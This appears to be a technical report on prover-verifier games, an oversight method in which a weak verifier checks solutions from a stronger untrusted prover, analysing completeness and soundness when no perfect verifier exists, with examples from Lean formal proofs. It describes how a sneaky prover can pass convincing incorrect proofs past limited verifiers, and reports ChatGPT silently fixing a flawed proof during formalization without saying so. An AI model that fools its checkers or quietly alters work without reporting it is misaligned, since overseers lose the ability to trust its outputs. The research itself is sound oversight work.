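# Completeness and soundness guarantees in oversight games when no perfect verifier is available

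## Checkability training and its assumption that a perfect verifier exists

Checkability training teaches a capable AI model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The capable model, the prover, gives an answer with a supporting solution or proof. The weaker model, the verifier, accepts or rejects the proof, or scores it between 0 and 1. Developers trust the verifier but not the prover, and they hope to get a prover whose correct solutions are accepted and a verifier that rejects incorrect ones. Checkability training is an oversight game, like debate between two AI systems before a judge. In these games, the designer sets the players' payoffs so that the game produces reliable answers even if the players are unreliable.

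The idea behind checkability training comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff started in 1985. A limited verifier can settle problems it could not settle alone by questioning a far more powerful prover, provided the verifier does its own part correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that classical theorists model the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, but a neural network comes with no such guarantee. The theorems behind checkability training still make a similar assumption, that the set of verifiers training can choose from includes at least one that makes no mistakes. Under this assumption, equilibrium play yields perfect checking. Few papers examine which guarantees remain without it.

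### A simple checking task

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game and tested it on a picture puzzle. Each image is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue cells containing one plus sign, three cells wide, in one of the two colours. The verifier must decide whether the plus is blue, but it can process only part of the image, so it cannot search the grid by itself. The prover has access to the whole image and sends the verifier a message. During training, the two networks learned a protocol in which the prover sends coordinates and the verifier checks that location, accepting if it finds a blue plus. When the image had no blue plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

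This protocol is good because it is both complete and sound. Completeness means that whenever the true answer is yes, some prover can get the verifier to accept. Soundness means that when the true answer is no, no prover can. Either property alone is not enough, because a verifier that accepts every message is complete and one that rejects every message is sound.

Completeness and soundness both depend on what the verifier can see. Suppose the experiment were changed so that the verifier's window was only two columns wide. Some images with a red plus also contain a patch whose first two columns match those of a blue plus but whose third, now hidden, does not. Accepting this two-column view would make the verifier unsound, and rejecting it would make the verifier incomplete, so no verifier limited to this window could be both sound and complete.

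### The game and the order of play

The verifier is rewarded for giving the right answer, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whatever the truth. Anil and colleagues write both objectives as logarithmic losses. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true answer, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier assigns to yes. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

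The strategies that the prover and verifier choose depend on who commits first. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The follower observes it and plays a best response, meaning the strategy with the highest payoff against that commitment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a Stackelberg equilibrium as a leader strategy that achieves the best possible payoff given that the follower best-responds. When the verifier leads, it commits to a checking rule, and the prover then looks for the proofs that do best against that rule.

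If the prover had to commit first, the verifier would exploit whatever the prover's messages revealed, so the prover would do best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". When the verifier commits first, the prover faces a fixed checking rule and can gain only by producing something that passes it.

The verifier must also commit to a strategy before the problem arrives. Otherwise it can ignore the proof and pick the constant answer that happens to be right for that problem. If the players move simultaneously, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a stalemate in which the verifier ignores the prover.

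Now the theorem. Call the set of verifiers that training can choose from the verifier class, written V. For Anil and colleagues it consists of rules that take a problem x and a message and output 0 or 1, and the verifier may play one rule or a random mixture. Write f(x) for the true answer. They assume that V contains a deterministic rule v\* with two features:

- some prover p satisfies v\*(x, p(x)) = f(x) for every problem x (completeness);
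- for every prover p and every problem x, v\*(x, p(x)) = 1 only if f(x) = 1 (soundness).

Theorem 2 relies on this premise. It states that in every version of the game where the verifier commits first and the problem arrives afterwards, reaching a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for having found a complete and sound protocol. The proof of sufficiency starts from the fact that a verifier that puts any weight on a faulty rule has a positive loss. Switching to v\* would reduce that loss to zero, so the faulty mixture cannot be the best commitment. This argument fails if the class does not contain v\*, because the verifier then has no perfect rule to switch to.

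### The version for language models

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school math problems. The verifier now reads a proposed solution z to a problem x and outputs a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, instead of answering the question itself. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known true answer, even if the reasoning is bad. The label c(x, z) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one.

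A single prover model plays two roles. As the helpful prover h it earns reward for convincing correct solutions, and as the sneaky prover s for convincing incorrect ones. The verifier's loss averages its mistakes on both:

$$l_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, l\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, l\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big)$$

Here l can be any loss that is zero when the score equals the truth and positive otherwise, such as cross-entropy. The prover's reward is r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution fits the assigned role and 0 if it does not. Kirchner and colleagues impose two conditions on it:

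- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always beats one that does not;
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role the more convincing one earns more.

Under these conditions, the helpful prover's best response to each problem is to submit the correct solution with the highest score, and the sneaky prover's is to submit the incorrect solution with the highest score.

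In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues assume that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that provers can implement any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. They prove that a verifier v\* and helpful prover h\* belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if checking is perfect, meaning that h\*'s solutions are always correct and always score 1, and every incorrect solution scores 0.

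### The step that needs a perfect verifier

One direction of the proof is routine. Suppose checking is perfect and s\* returns any incorrect solution. The helpful prover already receives r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover receives r(0, 1) and cannot do better, because every other incorrect solution also scores 0 and a correct one would violate its role. The verifier's loss is zero. No player gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

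The converse starts from an arbitrary equilibrium (v\*, h\*, s\*) and has to show that checking is perfect. Kirchner and colleagues open by stating that the verifier's loss is zero there. They then rule out the possible failures:

- Suppose h\* submits an incorrect solution to some problem. It could switch to a correct one and earn more, by the first reward condition.
- Suppose h\* submits a correct solution and v\* does not fully accept it. The verifier then has a positive loss, which contradicts the opening statement.
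- Suppose v\* gives a positive score to some incorrect solution z. If s\* currently submits a correct solution, it gains by switching to z. If it submits an incorrect one, the zero loss forces that solution's score to be 0, and switching to z again pays.

The opening statement relies on realizability. Kirchner and colleagues restrict the provers to a model family but let the verifier be any function from problem-solution pairs to scores. These functions include c, which gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one. A leader that commits to c has zero loss whatever the provers do. Loss is never negative, and a leader at equilibrium has chosen its best commitment, so the equilibrium loss must be zero.

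A small language model cannot compute every function. Once the verifier class is limited to functions such a model can compute, the proof's opening statement that a perfect verifier exists needs its own justification, and in general it has none. The provers still stick to their roles, because that follows from the reward conditions alone, and each still submits its most convincing option. But the verifier no longer has to give the best correct solution a score of 1 or the best incorrect one a score of 0.

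### Correctness is a separate matter from checkability

The definition of completeness above requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. A model that gets a tenth of its problems wrong fails it, even if the verifier accepts all the model's correct proofs and rejects all the incorrect ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call this unnatural, since a model can realistically answer some problems wrongly while giving correct and checkable proofs on others. They also had a practical motive, because provers trained to be both correct and checkable had turned out less accurate than provers trained for correctness alone.

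The remedy splits the work between a solver and two translators. The solver is fixed and trained only to be correct. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in checkable form and must keep its answer, a requirement called faithfulness. A sneaky translator receives the true answer, so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. Completeness now requires only that the verifier give the faithful translator's solution a score of 1 if it is correct. Soundness still requires a score of 0 for every incorrect solution. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator also argues for a wrong answer, so a sound verifier rejects both translators.

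Kim and Lee prove that equilibria of this game correspond to faithful translation with complete and sound checking. They state the crucial step more openly than Kirchner and colleagues, writing that some verifier achieves zero loss, "namely, a perfect classifier". They correctly add that the verifier at equilibrium need not itself be a perfect classifier, since it only has to handle the solutions that matter in play. Kirchner and colleagues treat a failure of completeness as a score of exactly 0, while Kim and Lee treat it as any score below 1, which still contradicts zero loss. The decoupling changes what the prover has to achieve but not the verifier's side of the theorem, which still assumes that a perfect classifier exists.

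### Two error rates for an imperfect verifier

To study verifiers that fall short, one needs quantities in place of yes-or-no properties. Keeping the prover's ability out of them, in the spirit of Kim and Lee, gives two numbers that describe the verifier alone:

$$e_c(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_{z\ \text{correct}} v(x,z)\Big] \qquad\qquad e_s(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z\ \text{incorrect}} v(x,z)\Big]$$

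The completeness error e_c is the probability, averaged over problems, that the verifier rejects the most convincing correct proof. The soundness error e_s is the probability, averaged over problems, that it accepts the most convincing incorrect proof. A verifier score between 0 and 1 is treated as an acceptance probability, and every problem has at least one correct proof and one incorrect proof.

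This form of completeness requires only that the verifier fully accept one correct proof of each problem, so the verifier may reject any number of other correct proofs. Soundness is stricter because it fails on a problem if even one incorrect proof convinces the verifier.

Both numbers are averages over problems, so they don't show how errors are distributed. A soundness error of 0.01 could mean that the verifier accepts the best fake one time in a hundred on every problem, or that it always accepts the best fake on one problem in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction by separating bounds on accepting each individual false claim from bounds on average error over tasks.

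A checking problem is realizable when the verifier class contains a verifier that makes no mistakes, which for the game means e_c = e_s = 0. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the word somewhat more strictly, to mean that the class contains a verifier that accepts exactly the right reasoning traces on every problem. Its main results are for that case, and it treats classes with no perfect verifier as a separate, "agnostic" setting. The assumption remains common. For example, *Verify to Amplify* (2026), on learned verifiers for step-by-step reasoning, assumes that the class contains an unknown target verifier that is always correct.

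### What equilibrium delivers when the class is restricted

The calculation that follows is derived here and is not a published theorem. Take the game of Kirchner and colleagues, but let the verifier commit only to members of V. The best responses are as before. Write a(x) for the highest score that v gives to a correct solution of x, and b(x) for the highest score it gives to an incorrect one. The verifier's loss after the provers have responded is

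$$L(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,l(a(x),1) + l(b(x),0)\,\big]$$

With the absolute loss l(v, c) = |v − c|, this equals (e_c + e_s)/2. An equilibrium exists whenever some member of V minimizes L over V, which is always the case when V is finite. So restricting the class does not by itself rule out an equilibrium.

The loss L(v) is zero exactly when e_c and e_s are both zero. If V contains no verifier with zero loss, every equilibrium has a positive loss, and its verifier fails completeness, soundness, or both. Mixing verifiers at random does not restore the guarantee, because a mixture can give some correct proof a score of 1 and every incorrect proof a score of 0 only if each verifier in the mixture does so too.

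An example with invented numbers shows how either completeness or soundness can fail. Let V contain two verifiers and all their mixtures. The strict verifier rejects every incorrect proof, but on half of the problems it also rejects every correct proof. The lenient verifier accepts every correct proof, but on 30% of the problems it also accepts at least one incorrect proof.

| Verifier's commitment | e_c | e_s | Sum |
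|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lenient | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lenient with probability 5/8, otherwise strict | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |

Under the absolute loss, the lenient verifier is the best commitment. The equilibrium is complete but unsound, because the sneaky prover succeeds every time on 30% of problems. If the lenient verifier accepted fakes on more than half of the problems, the strict verifier would be the best commitment, and the equilibrium would be sound but incomplete.

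Cross-entropy changes the outcome again. It assigns an infinite loss to a confident mistake, so the verifier has to mix its two strategies instead of committing to either. If it plays lenient with probability t, its loss is ½[−0.5 ln t − 0.3 ln(1 − t)], which is smallest at t = 5/8. This equilibrium is neither complete nor sound, and its two errors sum to more than those of the lenient verifier alone. The choice of loss function doesn't affect the guarantee in a realizable problem, where every admissible loss is zero at perfect checking, but here it determines which errors the equilibrium has and how large they are. The absolute loss at least favors the smallest sum of errors the class can reach, which is the error floor F.

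In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) make a related criticism from complexity theory. They restate the theorem of Anil and colleagues, making its premise explicit, and judge the theorem's strength "severely limited" by the requirement of zero soundness error. A proof system with no soundness error can handle only problems in NP, whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Systems that tolerate some error and allow several rounds of questions can handle problems in the much larger class PSPACE.

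Hammond and Adam-Day also state that without a perfect deterministic verifier, equilibrium in this game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. They call a system valid if its worst-case completeness and soundness errors sum to less than 1. Their example does show that a valid protocol can fail to be an equilibrium, because the prover may have a better way of fooling the verifier than the one it is using. Their argument about sufficiency contains a mistake, because the prover in their supposed equilibrium could get a higher payoff by switching strategies. Solving the same game again yields an equilibrium that is valid. The example therefore leaves sufficiency open under their loose standard of validity, though the derivation above settles it for perfect completeness and soundness. They then propose a different game, built on worst-case losses, whose approximate equilibria match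 valid proof systems. That theorem assumes that some valid system exists, which is weaker than assuming a perfect verifier exists but is still an existence assumption.

### What training aims for in practice

None of these researchers claims to achieve perfect completeness and soundness with real networks. Kirchner and colleagues write that both are impractical for neural networks and that their experiments seek only approximate versions. They ask for a helpful prover that is usually correct, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and few false acceptances on attacks found through limited optimisation. They also concede that their set-up does not exactly match the theorem, because language models cannot represent every mapping, and that they cannot guarantee finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. They alternate between training the verifier and the prover to find an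 approximate local equilibrium. Kim and Lee likewise describe their alternating rounds as a way to approximate the equilibrium.

This leaves two shortfalls that are easy to confuse. Training may stop short of equilibrium, and longer or better training could narrow that gap. The class may also contain no perfect verifier, in which case even the equilibrium has errors that training within the class cannot remove. Kirchner and colleagues touch on the second possibility when they remark that verification may be fundamentally impossible for a verifier with too little capability, but they do not relate this to the theorem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general, saying that a verifier working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones, which breaks both completeness and soundness.

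Anil and colleagues solved for Nash equilibria in their simulations because the gradients needed for a Stackelberg solution require a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it to test whether the verifier's checking remained reliable. They left open how approximate equilibria behave, and warned that deploying such a system before confirming that it had reached an equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

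## What it means for no available verifier to be perfect

A trained verifier can make mistakes because of its training, the class V, the information it sees, or the labels that mark proofs as correct. These causes need different remedies, and some can occur even when V contains a perfect verifier.

### Four reasons for a verifier's mistakes

Sometimes V contains a perfect verifier, but training has not found it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proves that when a finite class contains a perfect verifier, enough labelled examples will, with high probability, yield a verifier with as low an error rate as desired on reasoning drawn from the same source as the examples.

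The class of available verifiers can also be too limited. Anil and colleagues suggest all Boolean circuits up to some maximum size as one possible class. If separating correct proofs from incorrect ones takes a larger circuit, only a bigger verifier will help.

Making a verifier bigger does not help when it lacks information it needs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) studies how to translate a plain-language specification into a logical formula. Only the user knows what the specification was supposed to mean, so no automatic check can decide whether the formula matches it, though asking the user might settle the question.

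Finally, the verifier's training labels may be wrong, or correctness itself may be ill-defined. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that it is hard to specify when a formal expression means the same as an informal one, because informal language is inherently ambiguous. If two competent readers disagree about whether the expressions match and neither is mistaken, the verifier has no single correct answer to give.

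Wrong labels can raise a perfect verifier's measured error or leave it unchanged, depending on which kind of proof is mislabelled, as a calculation derived here shows. Suppose that on 3% of problems the labels mark one correct proof as incorrect, while another correct proof keeps its proper label. A perfect verifier accepts the mislabelled proof, so its measured soundness error is 0.03. Now suppose the labels instead mark an incorrect proof as correct. The measured errors stay at zero, because completeness only requires the verifier to accept one proof labelled "correct". But if a worse verifier accepted the incorrect proof, those same labels would not count it as an error.

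### Indistinguishable proofs and the error floor

Let z be a correct proof of problem x and z′ an incorrect proof of the same problem. They are indistinguishable if v(x, z) = v(x, z′) for every verifier v in V. For example, if every verifier in the class reads only the first thousand words of a proof, two much longer proofs that differ only in their last line are indistinguishable.

The error floor F is the smallest sum of completeness and soundness error that the class allows. Let μ be a probability distribution over V, from which the designer draws a verifier after the prover has submitted its proof. The prover knows μ but not the result of the draw, so what matters to it is the average score:

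$$v_\mu(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\,[v(x,z)] \qquad\qquad F = \min_{\mu}\,\big[e_c(v_\mu) + e_s(v_\mu)\big]$$

For some infinite classes, no mixture attains the minimum, and F is then the value that mixtures can approach but not reach. F also covers verifiers used without randomization, since a distribution can put all its weight on one verifier. If V contains a verifier that accepts everything, F cannot exceed 1, because that verifier has e_c = 0 and e_s = 1. Anil and colleagues include such constant rules in their class.

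### How indistinguishable proofs raise the floor

The following bound is derived here and is not a published theorem. Call a problem twinned if every one of its correct proofs has an indistinguishable incorrect partner, and let h be the share of problems that are twinned. Then every verifier in V, and every mixture, satisfies

$$e_c + e_s \;\ge\; h$$

To see why, fix a verifier v and a twinned problem x. As before, a(x) and b(x) are the highest scores v gives to a correct and to an incorrect proof of x.

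1. Let z be the correct proof with the score a(x). Its partner z′ has the same score, so b(x) ≥ a(x).
2. The problem contributes 1 − a(x) to the completeness error and b(x) to the soundness error. Together that is 1 − a(x) + b(x), which is at least 1.
3. A problem that is not twinned contributes at least 0, because scores lie between 0 and 1.
4. Averaging over all problems gives at least h.

The bound F ≥ h also holds for mixtures of verifiers. If every verifier gives z and z′ equal scores, their average scores are also equal, so step 1 still applies.

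A similar bound holds when the partners match only approximately. Suppose the scores of z and z′ differ by at most δ for every verifier in V. Then b(x) ≥ a(x) − δ, each such problem contributes at least 1 − δ, and F ≥ (1 − δ)h. So if the verifiers are only slightly better than chance at telling z from z′, the lower bound on F is only slightly below h.

A problem is twinned only if every correct proof has an indistinguishable partner, which leaves no correct proof that a verifier could accept while rejecting all the fakes. If a problem has a thousand correct proofs and only 999 of them have such partners, the bound may not apply, because completeness requires the verifier to accept at least one correct proof, not all of them. If some verifier accepts the remaining proof and rejects all the fakes, a helpful prover can learn to write that proof.

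### An example with 100 problems

Suppose there are 100 equally likely problems, ten of which are twinned. On the other 90, a single verifier in V accepts at least one correct proof of each problem and rejects every incorrect proof. Suppose V also contains versions of this verifier that differ only on the ten twinned problems. One version accepts the indistinguishable proofs of those problems, and another rejects every proof of them.

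| Treatment of the 10 twinned problems | e_c | e_s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reject | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Accept with probability 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

More generally, accepting with probability q gives e_c = 0.10(1 − q) and e_s = 0.10q. By the bound, the two errors must sum to at least h = 0.10, and each row of the table reaches this minimum, so F = 0.10. The designer can divide the total error between completeness and soundness but cannot reduce it.

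F belongs to the class, so it can fall if the class grows. Write F_all for the floor of the largest conceivable class, which contains every function of what the verifier sees. Any verifier's total error then splits into three parts, none of them negative:

$$e_c + e_s \;=\; \underbrace{(e_c + e_s - F)}_{\text{training}} \;+\; \underbrace{(F - F_{all})}_{\text{limits of the class}} \;+\; \underbrace{F_{all}}_{\text{missing information}}$$

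Statisticians divide a classifier's error in a similar way. Suppose training on the 100 problems produces a verifier with e_c = 0.07 and e_s = 0.08, a total of 0.15. Suppose that on six of the twinned problems the two proofs differ only in something the verifier never sees, while on the other four a larger network could detect the difference. Better training could remove 0.05 of the error, and a larger network another 0.04. The last 0.06 would remain until the verifier received more information. If the labels are wrong or correctness is ill-defined, all three parts become unreliable, because e_c and e_s depend on the labels.

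### A positive floor without indistinguishable proofs

The share h is only a lower bound on F, and F can be positive even when h is zero. Suppose there are two equally likely problems, each with one correct and one incorrect proof, and a class of two verifiers. Verifier A judges the first problem perfectly but accepts both proofs of the second, and verifier B does the reverse. The two proofs of each problem are distinguishable, because A separates the first pair and B separates the second.

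Even so, A alone has e_c = 0 and e_s = 0.5, and so does B. If the designer plays A with probability t, the fake on the first problem passes with probability 1 − t and the fake on the second with probability t. The average is 0.5 for every t, so F = 0.5. Mixing can lower the soundness error when verifiers accept different fakes of the same problem. A verifier that used A's rule on the first problem and B's on the second would be perfect, but the class does not contain it. The class is realizable only if a single verifier catches every fake and accepts a correct proof of each problem, so finding a different verifier to catch each fake is not enough.

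Missing information can have a similar effect. Suppose a request has two readings, that 90% of users intend the common one and 10% the rare one, and that each reading has one proof that fits it. A problem here is a request plus its intended reading, but the verifier sees only the request and the proof. It can tell the two proofs apart, and the best it can do is accept the proof for the common reading and reject the other. For the 10% of users who intend the rare reading, it then rejects the correct proof and accepts the incorrect one. Both errors are 0.10, and F is 0.20, twice the share of users with the rare reading.

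### Formal proofs, where a perfect verifier exists

Checking formal mathematical proofs is realizable by construction. Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof z of a formal statement x is correct if it follows Lean's rules. A program can apply those rules exactly, so a verifier class that contains a correctly written kernel contains a perfect verifier for this task.

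The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much such a verifier can check. Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Nobody had to follow the argument to know that it was valid. As recently as 2025, *On Learning Verifiers* said it was motivated partly by language models not being good enough to solve complex problems formally.

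A program that implements exact rules can still contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traced this to a missing check in the kernel's code and stressed that Lean's underlying theory was not at fault. The Lean developers issued a fix within an hour of the bug report. An older version of nanoda had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. The kernel bug let a prover derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, so every problem had an incorrect proof that would pass. By the definition of e_s, the faulty kernel therefore had a soundness error of 1. Still, a perfect verifier had only not yet been found in this case, since the rules were sound and the developers just had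 to correct the program.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker, con-leche, in response to such bugs. It has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that bugs in the compiler or runtime could still undermine this guarantee. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

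Completeness also depends on computing resources. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes how its author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. The same code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The first machine was in effect a verifier with the right rules but too little memory to check the proof.

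### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Suppose instead that x is a theorem stated in ordinary language, and z is a formal statement together with a formal proof. A submission is correct only if the proof is valid and the formal statement means the same as x. The kernel does not take x as input, so it accepts a valid proof whether it proves the intended theorem or some other one. If V contains only proof checkers, then for every correct submission there is an incorrect one that V cannot distinguish from it, so h = 1 and F = 1 (derived here). On its own, a verifier that is perfect for formal proofs therefore has the same total error on this task as one that accepts everything, although it does restrict the sneaky prover to true theorems.

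Xena gives the example of a line of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this statement, but it could accept a valid proof of a misstatement that happens to be true.

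Adding human experts to the verifier class lowers the floor, and experts helped in this way with the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, and specialists had examined the version in Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Expert checking gets harder as the definitions grow. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that the proof existed.

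Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to automate the comparison between an informal theorem and its formal version. Their system generates test statements that should or should not follow from the informal theorem, then uses Lean to check which of them follow from the formal version. It detected 89.6% of the mistranslations in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations. These rates come from a fixed set of examples, so they do not give the soundness error, which depends on the mistranslation most likely to pass the check among those a prover can find.

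Mohammad and Sheikh also describe mistranslations that are indistinguishable to their system. In convention drift, the formal statement follows a different notational convention from the original, but every test gives the same result. For these cases they propose a separate test of the statement's structure, which amounts to enlarging the verifier class. Whether convention drift is an error is debatable, since their definition treats a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the readings that competent mathematicians accept. Under that definition, correctness can also be ill-defined. If mathematicians split 60 to 40 between two readings that are not equivalent, no formal statement can match the reading of more than 60% of them.

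In other cases the meaning is clear, but only from material outside the sentence being translated. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out that formal statements depend on surrounding material and unstated conventions. They built a benchmark of 460 items with this context and a companion set of 146 items without it. A verifier that sees only the companion set may lack the information to judge a translation, however capable it is.

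### What formal checking leaves open about informal proofs

A valid formal proof does not show that the informal proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorization without saying so and produced a valid proof. Anyone who relied on Lean's acceptance to judge the original argument would have accepted an incorrect proof.

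Bastounis and colleagues found less elementary mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. That result concerns arbitrary texts, so we cannot infer from it how often a translator would fail on ordinary papers.

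The results in OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, have been checked to very different degrees. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, likewise found that many of the informal and formal versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways". Xena's author expected the remaining checks to succeed but noted that nobody had yet done them systematically.

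OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on that work (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing the faulty step, but one error is too little evidence to compare the reliability of manuscripts with and without code, especially since the results OpenAI formalized may have been the easier ones.

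## Completeness and soundness at exact and approximate equilibria

Even when the verifier's lowest achievable error is above zero, equilibrium play bounds its errors. A slightly looser bound holds when the verifier's commitment is only close to optimal.

### The equilibrium theorem without a perfect verifier

We derive the following theorem in this report. As before, the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game commits to a member of V or a mixture of members, and both provers play best responses, so the verifier's absolute loss is (e_c + e_s)/2.

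Call a commitment *within ε of the best* if its loss is at most ε above the lowest loss that any commitment can reach. A commitment is within ε of the best if and only if

$$e_c + e_s \;\le\; F + 2\varepsilon$$

1. By definition, F is the lowest value of e_c + e_s over all mixtures, so the lowest possible loss is F/2.
2. Being within ε of the best therefore means that (e_c + e_s)/2 ≤ F/2 + ε.
3. Doubling both sides gives the bound, and halving them again gives the converse.

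At an exact equilibrium, ε = 0 and the errors sum to exactly F. If F is also zero, both errors are zero because neither can be negative, so checking is perfect, as in the original theorem. That theorem assumes realizability, which is the special case F = 0 here.

In the example with 100 problems, F is 0.10 and the trained verifier has e_c = 0.07 and e_s = 0.08. Its loss is 0.075 and the lowest possible loss is 0.05, so ε = 0.025. The bound on e_c + e_s is therefore 0.15, which is the verifier's actual total.

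### What a bound on the sum leaves open

A verifier that rejects everything has e_c = 1 and e_s = 0. More generally, any verifier that gives every proof of x the same score g(x) has errors that sum to 1. The bound F + 2ε is therefore informative only if it is below 1. A verifier whose errors sum to 1 may still be useful on ordinary work. It could catch 99% of the mistakes people actually make and still have a soundness error of 1, because e_s depends only on the most convincing fake proof.

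The bound also does not determine how the total error is split between completeness and soundness. If the errors sum to 0.15, the soundness error could be anything from 0 to 0.15. A designer who cares more about soundness can minimize w·e_c + (1 − w)·e_s with a small w. In the earlier example, the strict verifier has errors (0.5, 0) and the lenient one has errors (0, 0.3). The lenient verifier is the best commitment with equal weights, but the strict one is better once soundness has more than 5/8 of the weight.

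Changing the weights moves the best commitment along the curve of attainable error pairs but can skip parts of it. If two verifiers accept different correct proofs of the same problem, a mixture accepts each proof only some of the time, so its completeness error is higher than the average of the two verifiers' errors. This can make part of the curve nonconvex, and no choice of weights selects a point inside that part.

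The weights can also shift unintentionally. In Kim and Lee's decoupled game, the faithful translator argues for whatever answer the solver gave, and their solver was right on 57% of test problems. If that rate also holds on the verifier's training problems, only about 29% of the solutions the verifier receives are correct, instead of half. The verifier's loss then puts extra weight on soundness, and a weaker solver would increase that weight further.

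### Provers that fall short of a best response

Real provers do not find the best response to every problem. Let L_obs be the absolute loss that the verifier shows against the trained provers. Suppose both provers keep to their roles, and let d be the average gap in acceptance probability between the best incorrect solution and the one the sneaky prover submits. Then (derived here)

$$e_c + e_s \;\le\; 2L_{obs} + d$$

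Only the sneaky prover's shortfall needs a correction, because it makes the verifier look better than it is, by d on average. A weak helpful prover makes the verifier look worse than it is, since the verifier might have accepted a better correct solution.

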